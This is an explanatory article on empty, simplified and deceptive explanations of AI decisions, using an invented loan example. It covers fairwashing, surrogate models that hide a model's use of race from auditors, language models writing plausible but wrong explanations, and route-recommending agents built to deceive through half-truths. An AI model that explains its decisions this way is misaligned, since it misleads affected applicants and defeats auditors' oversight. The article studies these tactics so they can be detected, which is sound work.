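# Empty and deceptive explanations of AI decisions, and how they make unfair models look fair

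## What is an explanation of a model's decision, and how is it judged?

Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets parole and what is wrong with a patient. Many of these are black-box models, which means the people who have to judge them cannot see or cannot follow their inner workings. An explanation of a decision is an account, in terms a person can understand, of why the model gave the output it did. Black-box models are usually given post-hoc explanations, which are produced by a separate method after the model is built. Because the method is separate, the explanation may not match how the model made the decision.

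A placebic explanation is worded as a reason but gives its audience no information about how the decision was made ("we refused your application because it did not qualify"). A deceptive explanation is one that someone made or chose in order to mislead its audience about the model. An explanation can also mislead unintentionally. Fairwashing means giving the false impression that a model is fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied how a company could use explanations to do this.

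### One refusal and three audiences

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a black-box model, and the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank is the provider because it runs the model and supplies the explanations. The applicant is the affected person. A regulator or researcher who checks the model or its explanations from outside is an auditor.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things the applicant might want: to understand why the bank refused her, to have grounds for contesting the refusal, and to know what she could change to get the loan next time. The bank needs some grasp of its own model, and Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, expect financial institutions to be wary of models whose workings they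 do not know. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a full account could expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system, so the bank also has reasons to reveal little. The regulator cares less about this one applicant than about the pattern over thousands of decisions, including whether the model discriminates. A global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour, is therefore more useful to the regulator than the local explanation of a single output that the applicant wants.

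These interests can conflict. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, uses a very similar loan case. It grants that the bank's interests might differ from the customer's but assumes that the bank's explanations are truthful. That simplification is reasonable in a study of legal requirements, but research on fairwashing drops it.

In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the credit discrimination statute. They find that it was meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, says in its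 official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and that those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short.

### The main kinds of explanation

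A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that the provider offers as an approximation of the black-box model. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, worked with three common forms:

- A rule list is a series of rules in which the first one that applies settles the case: "if the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse; otherwise, if she earns £35,000 or more, approve; otherwise, refuse."
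- A decision tree sends each applicant down one branch or another at every question: "Does she own her home? If so, are her debts below £10,000?"
- Logistic regression adds up weighted points, such as plus two for a steady job and minus three for a missed payment, and turns the total into a probability.

Some lenders could use a decision tree or a rule list to make their decisions, and anyone who read it would see the actual procedure. A surrogate looks the same, but a different model makes the decisions.

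Feature attribution gives each feature, or input to the model, a signed number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives the example of a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model predicted a 94% probability of default. The combined LIME and SHAP scores were +0.33 for the size of the loan, which raised the predicted risk, and −0.06 for income, which lowered it. Such scores depend on the method used. Across the cases explained in the paper, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

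A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed using such explanations for automated decisions, give the example of telling an applicant that the bank refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000. Part of the appeal is that the bank can produce this explanation without examining the model's inner workings. A refusal usually has several true counterfactuals, involving income, debts, the size of the loan or some combination, and the smallest change is not always the easiest for the applicant to make. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving her more than one.

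The last kind of explanation is prose that a language model writes from attributions, or from the rules and the application. Pratama and Tseng had a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, turn the scores from their credit case into a short paragraph for a loan officer. The prompt included the correct direction of each main factor. The paragraph still listed the applicant's age, income and business purpose as reasons for the risk, when all three lowered it according to the scores, and it left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Correct inputs and careful instructions therefore do not guarantee a correct account, though a single case with such a small model cannot show how often these reversals happen.

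A true reason may still be of little use to the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application explained only that the assets were too high. That reason was correct, but a family that acted on it alone would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V encoded seven sets of rules, covering areas from access to cloud software to food assistance and student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had several independent grounds, citing one correct ground almost never gave the applicant enough to reverse it. Of the 20 language models tested, the strongest commercial ones cited enough grounds in 92% to 99% of such refusals. Checking whether the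 stated reasons were correct barely helped to identify the explanations that cited too few.

An explanation can be judged by whether the applicant can act on it, by its faithfulness, and by its plausibility. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and it matters most to an auditor who wants to use the explanation as evidence. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count it as a weakness of current techniques that misleading explanations can appear plausible.

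### Fidelity and the parity gap on ten cases

A simpler test for surrogate models is to count how often the surrogate agrees with the black-box model. In an invented example, a bank has ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B, and the groups differ by race. Race is a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic that the decisions should not depend on. The bank explains its model with a one-line surrogate that approves anyone who earns at least £35,000. The applicant from the running case is number 9.

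| Applicant | Group | Income | Black-box model | Surrogate | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | £52,000 | approve | approve | yes |
| 2 | A | £47,000 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3 | A | £41,000 | approve | approve | yes |
| 4 | A | £33,000 | approve | refuse | no |
| 5 | A | £24,000 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 6 | B | £49,000 | approve | approve | yes |
| 7 | B | £44,000 | refuse | approve | no |
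| 8 | B | £31,000 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 9 | B | £30,000 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 10 | B | £22,000 | refuse | refuse | yes |

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. Write *b* for the black-box model, *c* for the surrogate and *X* for the complainant group, the people whose decisions the bank has to explain (the technical papers call them the "suing group"). Then

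$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{\text{number of people } x \text{ in } X \text{ for whom } c(x) = b(x)}{\text{number of people in } X}$$

The outputs match in eight cases out of ten, so the fidelity is 0.8. Whether that is high depends on how lopsided the decisions are. If a bank refuses nine applicants in ten, a surrogate that outputs "refuse" for every applicant would have a fidelity of 0.9 but explain nothing.

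The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

$$\text{parity gap} = \left| P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group B}) \right|$$

The black-box model approves four of the five applicants in group A and one of the five in group B, a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The surrogate approves three in group A and two in group B, a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It agrees with the model on eight of the ten applicants but looks fairer, with a gap one third the size. The two disagree on applicant 4, from group A, whom the model approved on £33,000, and applicant 7, from group B, whom it refused on £44,000. Anyone who suspected the bank of discrimination would want to see those two decisions, and the surrogate reverses both. Aïvodji and colleagues call it fairwashing when a surrogate has high fidelity but is much less unfair than the model.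 Their examples are far more polished than this one, but the pattern is the same if the bank presents its income rule as evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

Other measures of fairness include equal opportunity, which compares the groups only on people who turned out to deserve the favourable decision. Different measures can favour different models. Aïvodji and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, to predict which customers would take up a savings product. The neural network had the smaller parity gap between age groups (0.09 against 0.10), but the random forest did much better on equal opportunity (0.04 against 0.09).

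### Discrimination without the sensitive attribute

The bank in the example never gave its model anyone's race. Suppose everyone in group A lives in the north of the city and everyone in group B lives in the south, and the model requires an income of £32,000 in northern postcodes and £45,000 in southern ones. Those two thresholds produce all ten decisions in the table. The postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it.

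Proxy discrimination has a long history in credit. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites redlining, the illegal practice of using ZIP codes to discriminate by race, as the standard example. Machine learning models can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), if the outcome a model predicts is associated with race, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes between a feature being a proxy and a model using it as one, so a case against the bank needs evidence of what the model does with the postcode as well as a link between postcode and race.

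Proxies are also hard to list in advance. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), a researcher at the lender Upstart, names surnames and occupations alongside ZIP codes, and notes that features can also be linked to race in combination. He gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for some members of one group and for nobody else. Averaged over all applicants, this feature may reveal little about group membership, but a flexible model can use it to single out exactly the people with a "yes". Auditing is also difficult because lenders seldom observe an applicant's race and usually have to estimate it, often from surname and address. Sharma points out that these estimates can bias the measured disparity between groups, so the parity gap in the table may differ from the real one.

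US law bars credit scoring models from using race as an input. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published that April, allows scoring systems to use age within limits but no other protected characteristic. The rule also ended the "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could violate the regulation because of its unequal results. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

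The absence of race from an explanation is therefore little evidence that the model is fair, since a list of the model's inputs would lack it whether or not the model discriminated. The bank's counterfactual for applicant 9 is true, because she would have got the loan with £45,000. But she would have to compare her requirement with that of somebody in the north of the city to find out that her postcode had added £13,000 to it.

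## What separates a faithful explanation from an empty, simplified or deceptive one?

The postcode rule matters even more for applicant 7 than for applicant 9, whose income was below the threshold in both parts of the city. Applicant 7 earned £44,000, just below the southern threshold and well above the northern one, so he was refused the loan because of his address.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

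Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and measure faithfulness and plausibility separately, because an explanation can have either one without the other. Here are four explanations that the bank could give applicant 7:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "We require £45,000 in your postcode and £32,000 in the north." | A printout of the model's several thousand numerical weights |
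| Unfaithful | "Your debts are too high for your income." (The model ignores debts.) | "Your surname has too many letters." |

The printout is complete and accurate, but the applicant could not follow it or find it convincing. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a design study on detecting fake reviews, warns of both accurate rationales that nobody can use and readable stories only weakly connected to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst of all. The surname letter would at least make the applicant complain, but in their example a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

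People cannot check faithfulness by reading an explanation. If they understood the model well enough to judge, Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. An experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, illustrates this. They told participants that an AI had predicted whether past Eurovision songs came first or last. There was no such AI; the researchers set the predictions themselves. For the explanations they picked a line of each song's lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had most influenced the prediction, and asked it to write up the reasoning. Of the 23 participants who commented on how plausible the results were, only two called them implausible. Some of the explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, the country and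 the lyrics. No participant noticed. (The effect on trust was mixed, and the study was small.)

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing, so they would follow the system when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights would never show what the system had relied on.

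Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. A surrogate should therefore reproduce the model's decisions, which is what fidelity measures.
- A model that decides similar cases alike has reasoned alike, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some inputs matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest should then change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones should not.

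The deletion test would show that the letter about debts is unfaithful, since the model refuses applicant 7 with or without them. But these tests are much better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful, and they can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because the results of such tests vary across tasks and models.

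### Information, truth and intent

Faithfulness and plausibility do not distinguish an honest mistake about the applicant's debts from a lie about them, and "your application did not meet our criteria" is hard to place in the table. It helps to ask separately whether an explanation gives information about the model, whether that information is true, and whether someone intended the audience to believe something false.

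An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might have reached its decision. "Your application did not meet our criteria" fits any refusal by any model, so it is placebic, even though it is true. The Eurovision explanations, by contrast, each made a specific but baseless claim about a line of lyrics. Spillner and colleagues call these "bogus explanations", meaning plausible ones with no faithfulness at all.

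An explanation also conveys what its audience will reasonably infer from it. "Your income was too low" is literally true of applicant 7, but he would probably infer that everyone faces the same income requirement, which is false.

| Explanation given to applicant 7 | Specific claim about the model? | True? | False belief intended? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your application did not meet our criteria." | no | yes, trivially | no | placebic |
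| "Your debts were too high", from an attribution method that the bank trusted | yes | no | no | mistaken |
| "Your income was too low", from a bank that wanted a short letter | yes | in part | no | simplified |
| "Your income was too low", from a bank that wanted to hide its postcode rule | yes | in part | yes | deceptive |

The simplified and deceptive letters have identical wording, so the applicant cannot tell them apart, and in both cases doesn't learn that there is a postcode rule to contest. Intent matters more to a regulator, because a bank that simplified carelessly may correct its letters once someone points out the problem, whereas a bank that meant to hide the rule has a reason to look for another sentence that hides it. The kinds also overlap, since a placebic letter is deceptive if the bank sends it to stop applicants from suspecting the postcode rule.

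An explanation can deceive without containing a false sentence. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) borrow a scale of dishonesty that ranks half-truths, withholding information, bullshit and lies from least to most culpable. They built AI agents that recommended driving routes in the agents' own interest, as a shopkeeper might pay for traffic past the shop. One agent gave people many true but useless remarks about topography and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with slower ones. Each persuaded people to change their route more than 43% of the time. The rate was 10.7% for an agent that recommended equally bad routes but only listed the options by speed, with no explicit explanation.

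Deception can also be more or less intentional. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates unintentional deception, which comes from the limits of a method or from human biases, from intentional deception by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. In a grey area between them, a provider knows the limits of its method and ignores or exploits them. Suppose the bank's analysts discover that their attribution method keeps assigning the postcode's influence to debts, and they keep using it because letters about debts draw fewer complaints. It is hard to call the result an accident, even though they fabricated nothing. Tekkesinoglu warns that auditors and regulators will struggle to distinguish this kind of exploitation from a good-faith choice of method.

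### When does an explanation mislead?

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, give a definition that needs no evidence of intent. Let *b* be the black-box model and *c* its explanation. Write *T*(*c*) = 1 if a user who sees the explanation decides to trust the model, and 0 if not. Write *T*\*(*b*) = 1 if the model deserves to be trusted, and 0 if not. Then

$$c \text{ is misleading if } T(c) \neq T^*(b)$$

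Bad explanations can cause misplaced distrust as well as misplaced trust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how an unfaithful or overly complicated explanation can lead people to doubt outputs that would have helped them.

The definition is useful because it concerns the decision that matters, but it has some odd consequences. An entirely false explanation can count as not misleading, provided the user trusts the model and the model is good. The definition also has no baseline for trust, so someone who trusts every model counts as misled by any explanation of a bad one, even a perfectly faithful explanation. Applying the definition also requires someone to determine whether the model deserves trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this by showing some participants the model itself, which they had made readable for the purpose. This is rarely possible with a real bank's black-box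 model.

One might expect that a surrogate with perfect fidelity could not mislead anyone. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that it can. They assume that users decide whether to trust a model largely by looking at which features appear in its explanation: they want to see some features and object to others, such as race. The proof uses one permitted feature, *x*₁, and one prohibited feature, *x*₂, which always has exactly the same value. The model uses only the prohibited feature and the surrogate uses only the permitted one:

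$$b(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad c(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because *x*₁ = *x*₂ for everybody, the surrogate and the model always give the same output, and the fidelity is exactly 1. But a user who would have rejected the model for relying on *x*₂ finds nothing to object to in the surrogate. The theorem shows only that the surrogate is "potentially" misleading, because the proof rests on an assumption about how users react. The law students in the paper's user study reacted much as predicted.

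The same thing could happen in the invented city. Suppose the bank's model used race, and required an income of £32,000 from group A and £45,000 from group B. The bank publishes a surrogate that requires £32,000 in the north and £45,000 in the south. Since the two groups live apart, the surrogate matches the model on all ten applicants without mentioning race. Its parity gap is still 0.6, because identical decisions produce identical approval rates. A surrogate with perfect fidelity can therefore hide the reason for a disparity while still showing its full size. A surrogate can make the gap look smaller, as the one-line income rule did, only by deciding differently from the model on at least one applicant.

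A made-up applicant would reveal the difference. If a member of group A lived in the south and earned £40,000, the race-based model would approve them and the surrogate would refuse them. But nobody like that lives in the city, so measuring fidelity on real applicants would miss the case. This is also a problem for the assumption that models with the same decisions reason in the same way. That may be true of models that agree on every conceivable input, but fidelity is measured only on a sample of people.

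Real features seldom copy each other exactly, and a second theorem by Lakkaraju and Bastani covers the approximate case. It gives a ceiling on how often the best explanation without prohibited features will disagree with the model:

$$\text{disagreement} \le d + 2r + a$$

Here *d* is how often the best readable explanation of any kind disagrees with the model. *r* is how often the model disagrees with its closest imitation among models that avoid the prohibited features, and *r* is small when the permitted features can stand in for the prohibited ones. *a* is the extra disagreement from also keeping prohibited features out of the readable explanation of that imitation. If *d* and *r* are 1% each and *a* is 0.5%, the disagreement is at most 3.5%, and anyone content with 95% fidelity would accept the explanation. In the paper's test, on records of bail decisions from US state courts, the model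 used race and gender. An explanation that included both features had a fidelity of 98.9%, and one that left them out had 98.2%, a difference too small to alert anyone to the omission.

### Simplification and its limits

Every readable explanation leaves things out, so omission alone cannot be the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means it will depart from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of cases. The bank's income rule, for example, is a reasonable guide for applicants who earn £20,000 or £50,000 but a poor one for those in between.

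The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, and that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black-box models. Sullivan (2024) responds in *SIDEs* from the philosophy of science. Scientists often distort things on purpose, and philosophers call these distortions idealisations. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it still explains how gases behave. The London Underground map straightens the tunnels, but passengers can still use it to find their way. The philosopher Will Fleisher had argued in 2022 that attribution methods such as LIME are idealisations in the same sense, because they simplify the model, pick out the features that made a difference, and focus on one pattern in its behaviour. Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but replies that a method intended to provide a good idealisation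 can fail to do so.

Her example of a miss is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres and let nitrogen from farms travel much further. That put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to drop the shortcut. The gas law's falsehood is harmless because interactions between particles make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, but the Dutch shortcut changed the answer to the question people were asking, which was who was responsible for the pollution.

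This fits the theory of idealisation that Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a good explanation keeps whatever made a difference to the outcome and distorts only what did not. She turns it into a series of checks:

1. Is the purpose of the explanation the right one for the situation?
2. Is there a justified practice of idealising that suits this purpose?
3. Does the explanation pass a test that reflects the aims of that practice?
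4. Does the audience understand what the explanation is for and where it stops being accurate?

If a regulator wants to know why the race-based model refuses people, it is suitable to keep only what made a difference. Whether the postcode surrogate, which omits race, is acceptable for that purpose depends on the test. Sullivan offers several. Her "map" test requires the surrogate to give the same output as the model for every input, and this one does so for the city's real applicants. Her "elimination" test checks whether the model would decide the same way without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. One way to apply it is to switch each applicant's race and leave everything else alone. Seven of the ten decisions stay the same, but applicants 3 and 4, from group A, would lose their loans, and applicant 7 would get his. Race made the difference in those three cases, so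 the surrogate leaves out something it should have kept.

Sullivan also considers a probabilistic version, in which a test only has to hold for more than a set share of cases. In this example, elimination holds for 70% of applicants. She thinks even 80% may be too low when people want the actual reason for a decision, although a looser standard could suit engineers looking for faults in a model. She suggests that an explanation may need to pass both the map and elimination tests. Few explanations could be shown to pass both, because she knew of no experimental way to test for elimination, and the best attribution method in one comparison she cites approached only 85% agreement with its model.

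The bank may leave race out only when it is advising an applicant on how to get the loan next time. He needs to know what he can change, and he cannot change his race. "We would approve you if you earned £1,000 more" is good advice for applicant 7. Sullivan holds that such advice may omit even the main reason for a decision, as long as the recipient understands that it is advice and does not explain why the model refused. This condition is reasonable but easy to abuse, because the bank does the labelling and would be glad to give only advice. Her first check limits this abuse because it covers the purpose an explanation should serve as well as the one it does serve. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs the reason for it, which advice does not give even when it is correctly labelled.

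The comparison with physics is weakest on the last check. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working and switch to other equations at high pressure, but a loan applicant has no idea where a surrogate goes wrong. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all often fail as idealisations of this kind. As a remedy, she considers using several methods together, so that each makes up for gaps in the others. But someone would have to decide how to weigh them when they conflict, and several explanations can confuse ordinary users, so she thinks this may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

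### Choosing explanations that people like

A provider can produce unfaithful explanations without intending to deceive anyone. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that someone who optimizes post-hoc explanations "to placate subjective demands" may, "deliberately or not", produce misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to hiring and university admissions, where institutions attribute their choices to qualities such as leadership or originality, but journalists and social scientists have found racial or gender discrimination behind those choices.

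This could happen at the bank. Suppose its design team tests two explanation methods on a panel of applicants. One method produces letters about postcodes, which the panel finds confusing and unfair. The other produces letters about debts, which the panel rates as clear and reasonable, so the team adopts it. Nobody has lied, but the panel could not see the model, so it could only rate how plausible the letters were. It marked down the accurate letters, the ones about postcodes, because the truth was unwelcome. When a model does something its users would object to, they are likely to reject the faithful explanation. In those cases, which matter most, choosing a method by user satisfaction is therefore worse than choosing at random.

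Training can also favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. Lipton describes a system in which one model played a game while another learned to explain the first model's strategy by imitating explanations from human players. Training rewarded the explaining model for sounding like those players, so its explanations might not describe the playing model's decisions, "however plausible they appear". Jacovi and Goldberg likewise find no guarantee that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce faithful ones.

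*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as something the explainer has an incentive to pursue, rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. Research on what people want from explanations strengthens this incentive by showing that people prefer partial accounts to complete ones, like comparisons with an alternative, and take little interest in probabilities. Masters and colleagues argue that anyone who knows these preferences also knows how best to deceive people, and they designed their route-recommending agents around those preferences.

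User testing is still worth doing. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* found that users can experience accounts of a model's internals as opaque or arbitrary, which leaves them no better able to question a decision than before. But the test for faithfulness can come first. The bank's team could have checked both methods by deleting the debts from a few applications. It would have seen that the model still refused those applications, and would never have shown the panel the letters about debts. It could then have spent its user testing on making the postcode letters easier to understand.

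## Do explanations without content make people trust a system?

The bank's design team could also have shown its panel the placebic letter, "Your application did not meet our criteria." That letter takes no effort to write and contains no claim that an auditor could prove false. If applicants accept it as readily as a real explanation, the bank has little reason to write anything better. Psychologists began studying such empty reasons in the 1970s by asking strangers at a photocopier for favours.

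### The copier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) introduced the idea of placebic information in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. They approached 120 people who were about to use a copier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), and the rest heard an empty one: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" Everyone at a copier has to make copies, so this reason adds nothing to the request.

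The researchers expected the empty reason to work no better than no reason if people considered what they heard, and as well as the real reason if people habitually granted any favour that came with a reason. They expected people to stop following this habit when the favour was large, meaning the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person.

For a small favour, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason (9 of 15), 93% when they heard the empty one (14 of 15) and 94% when they heard the real one (15 of 16). For a large favour the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%, with about 25 people in each group. The empty reason had lost its whole effect. Even the real reason's advantage fell short of statistical significance, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the reasons made no difference. Researchers usually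 want it below 0.05.)

The famous jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of only five people out of 15. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis, although the pattern of results did not differ detectably between the two experimenters.

In a second experiment, the researchers posted a pointless questionnaire from an unknown sender to 80 addresses in Manhattan, half of them physicians'. It asked, for example, whether libraries or parks were more enjoyable. Physicians returned it more often when the covering letter had a familiar form, either a signed request or an unsigned demand, than when it mixed the two (55% against 32%). People picked at random from the telephone directory showed no such pattern (20% against 37%). Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that these people were used to other kinds of letter, which is plausible, but they had not predicted it.

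Valerie Folkes tried to repeat the copier result in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) and could not. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter's reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was feeling really sick. Both requests gave a reason, so people must have listened to the content. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original findings, and Folkes concluded that people do think about such requests. Not wanting to wait is a selfish reason rather than an empty one, so people may still agree out of habit unless the reason sounds wrong to them. But that would not explain the results of the two later studies.

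### Empty explanations in software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. Ten people used a version without explanations. Ten saw real explanations, for example that the app used age, weight and height to work out a minimum calorie intake. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." For lunch, every version recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

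Participants trusted the app almost as much with empty explanations as with real ones. They rated five statements about trust on a five-point scale, and on four of them the two groups with explanations had the same median, 4. The exception was "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", where the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people who read empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who read real ones and two who read none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

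This is weak evidence. All the participants were Germans with an IT background, and the researchers did not test their results for significance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.09 for the difference between none and four out of ten. The version with empty explanations told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result, because the algorithm had calculated it. All four who chose the salad gave the best possible result as their motive, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the empty reason given for it.

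Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, ran a similar comparison with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommends maths exercises. One group saw a real explanation, which estimated how many attempts the pupil would need and included a chart of how many attempts similar pupils had needed. A second group saw an empty explanation, that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and a third saw none. Pupils who saw the real explanation trusted the site more than either of the other groups did, at least when the researchers averaged several questions about trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the other two groups, and the pupils who saw the empty explanation gave the site the lowest median scores for competence and integrity.

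In the comments, one pupil objected that the site "just says calculated by the algorithm", while another saw the same sentence as a reason for trust. Two pupils who had seen no explanation seemed to believe they had received one. Pupils given empty explanations accepted more of the recommended exercises than those given none (p = 0.039), though they reported no more trust.

Spillner and colleagues found a hint of the opposite with their made-up explanations of Eurovision results. Eighty people made their own guesses, then saw the supposed AI's predictions, which were right half the time, and could change their answers. Forty of them also saw the made-up explanations, and seven of these switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. But the group with explanations reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against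 −0.55. None of these differences was significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better from the start (70% correct against 63%), so its members had less reason to switch.

Weak explanations can also backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that supposedly led to the label. "Strong" highlights covered eyes, ears and snouts, and "weak" ones covered the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The students then estimated the classifier's accuracy and predicted whether it would label 50 new photographs correctly.

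On both measures, students who had seen weak highlights thought the classifier significantly less accurate than students who had seen none, although both groups had seen it be right equally often. Students who had seen strong highlights did not rate it as more accurate than those who had seen none. A highlight on a patch of grass may look silly, but it is not placebic, because it shows something specific that the model supposedly relied on. It could even be faithful, as Nourani and colleagues point out, since a classifier may well rely on the grass.

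The effect of an empty explanation may also depend on whether people think it comes from a human or a machine. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. Bingjie Liu found in 2021 that empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. But Pias and colleagues found in 2024 that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it came with an empty explanation than when it came with none.

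### Why the results differ

The stakes explanation has the most direct support, because Langer and colleagues varied the size of the favour within one experiment. Letting someone copy a few pages takes a minute. Eiband and colleagues chose a nutrition app because the risk was low, and left high-risk decisions, such as medical ones, for later work. A pupil who accepts an unsuitable maths exercise loses little, which may be why the empty explanation changed what pupils clicked on but not how much they trusted the site.

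A refused loan is like the large favour, because the applicant has every reason to read the letter closely and notice that its explanation is empty. An employee who approves hundreds of such letters a week has much less at stake in each one, and may let them through because they look like explanations. No experiment here tested readers in that position.

The effect may also depend on whether people decide before they see the system's recommendation. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people who had already guessed became attached to their answers. Users of the nutrition app saw its recommendation before choosing a meal, so they had no earlier choice to defend.

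Expertise seems to offer little protection against empty explanations. The nutrition app's users all had an IT background, and most of those who read the empty sentences still felt they understood the algorithm. Someone can know a lot about computers without knowing what a particular app does. Explanations also influence people who can check the outputs for themselves. The students saw every mistake the classifier made, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but the highlights still changed their estimates of its accuracy.

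In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to assess six applicants for an office job, using each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants reported how closely the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm.

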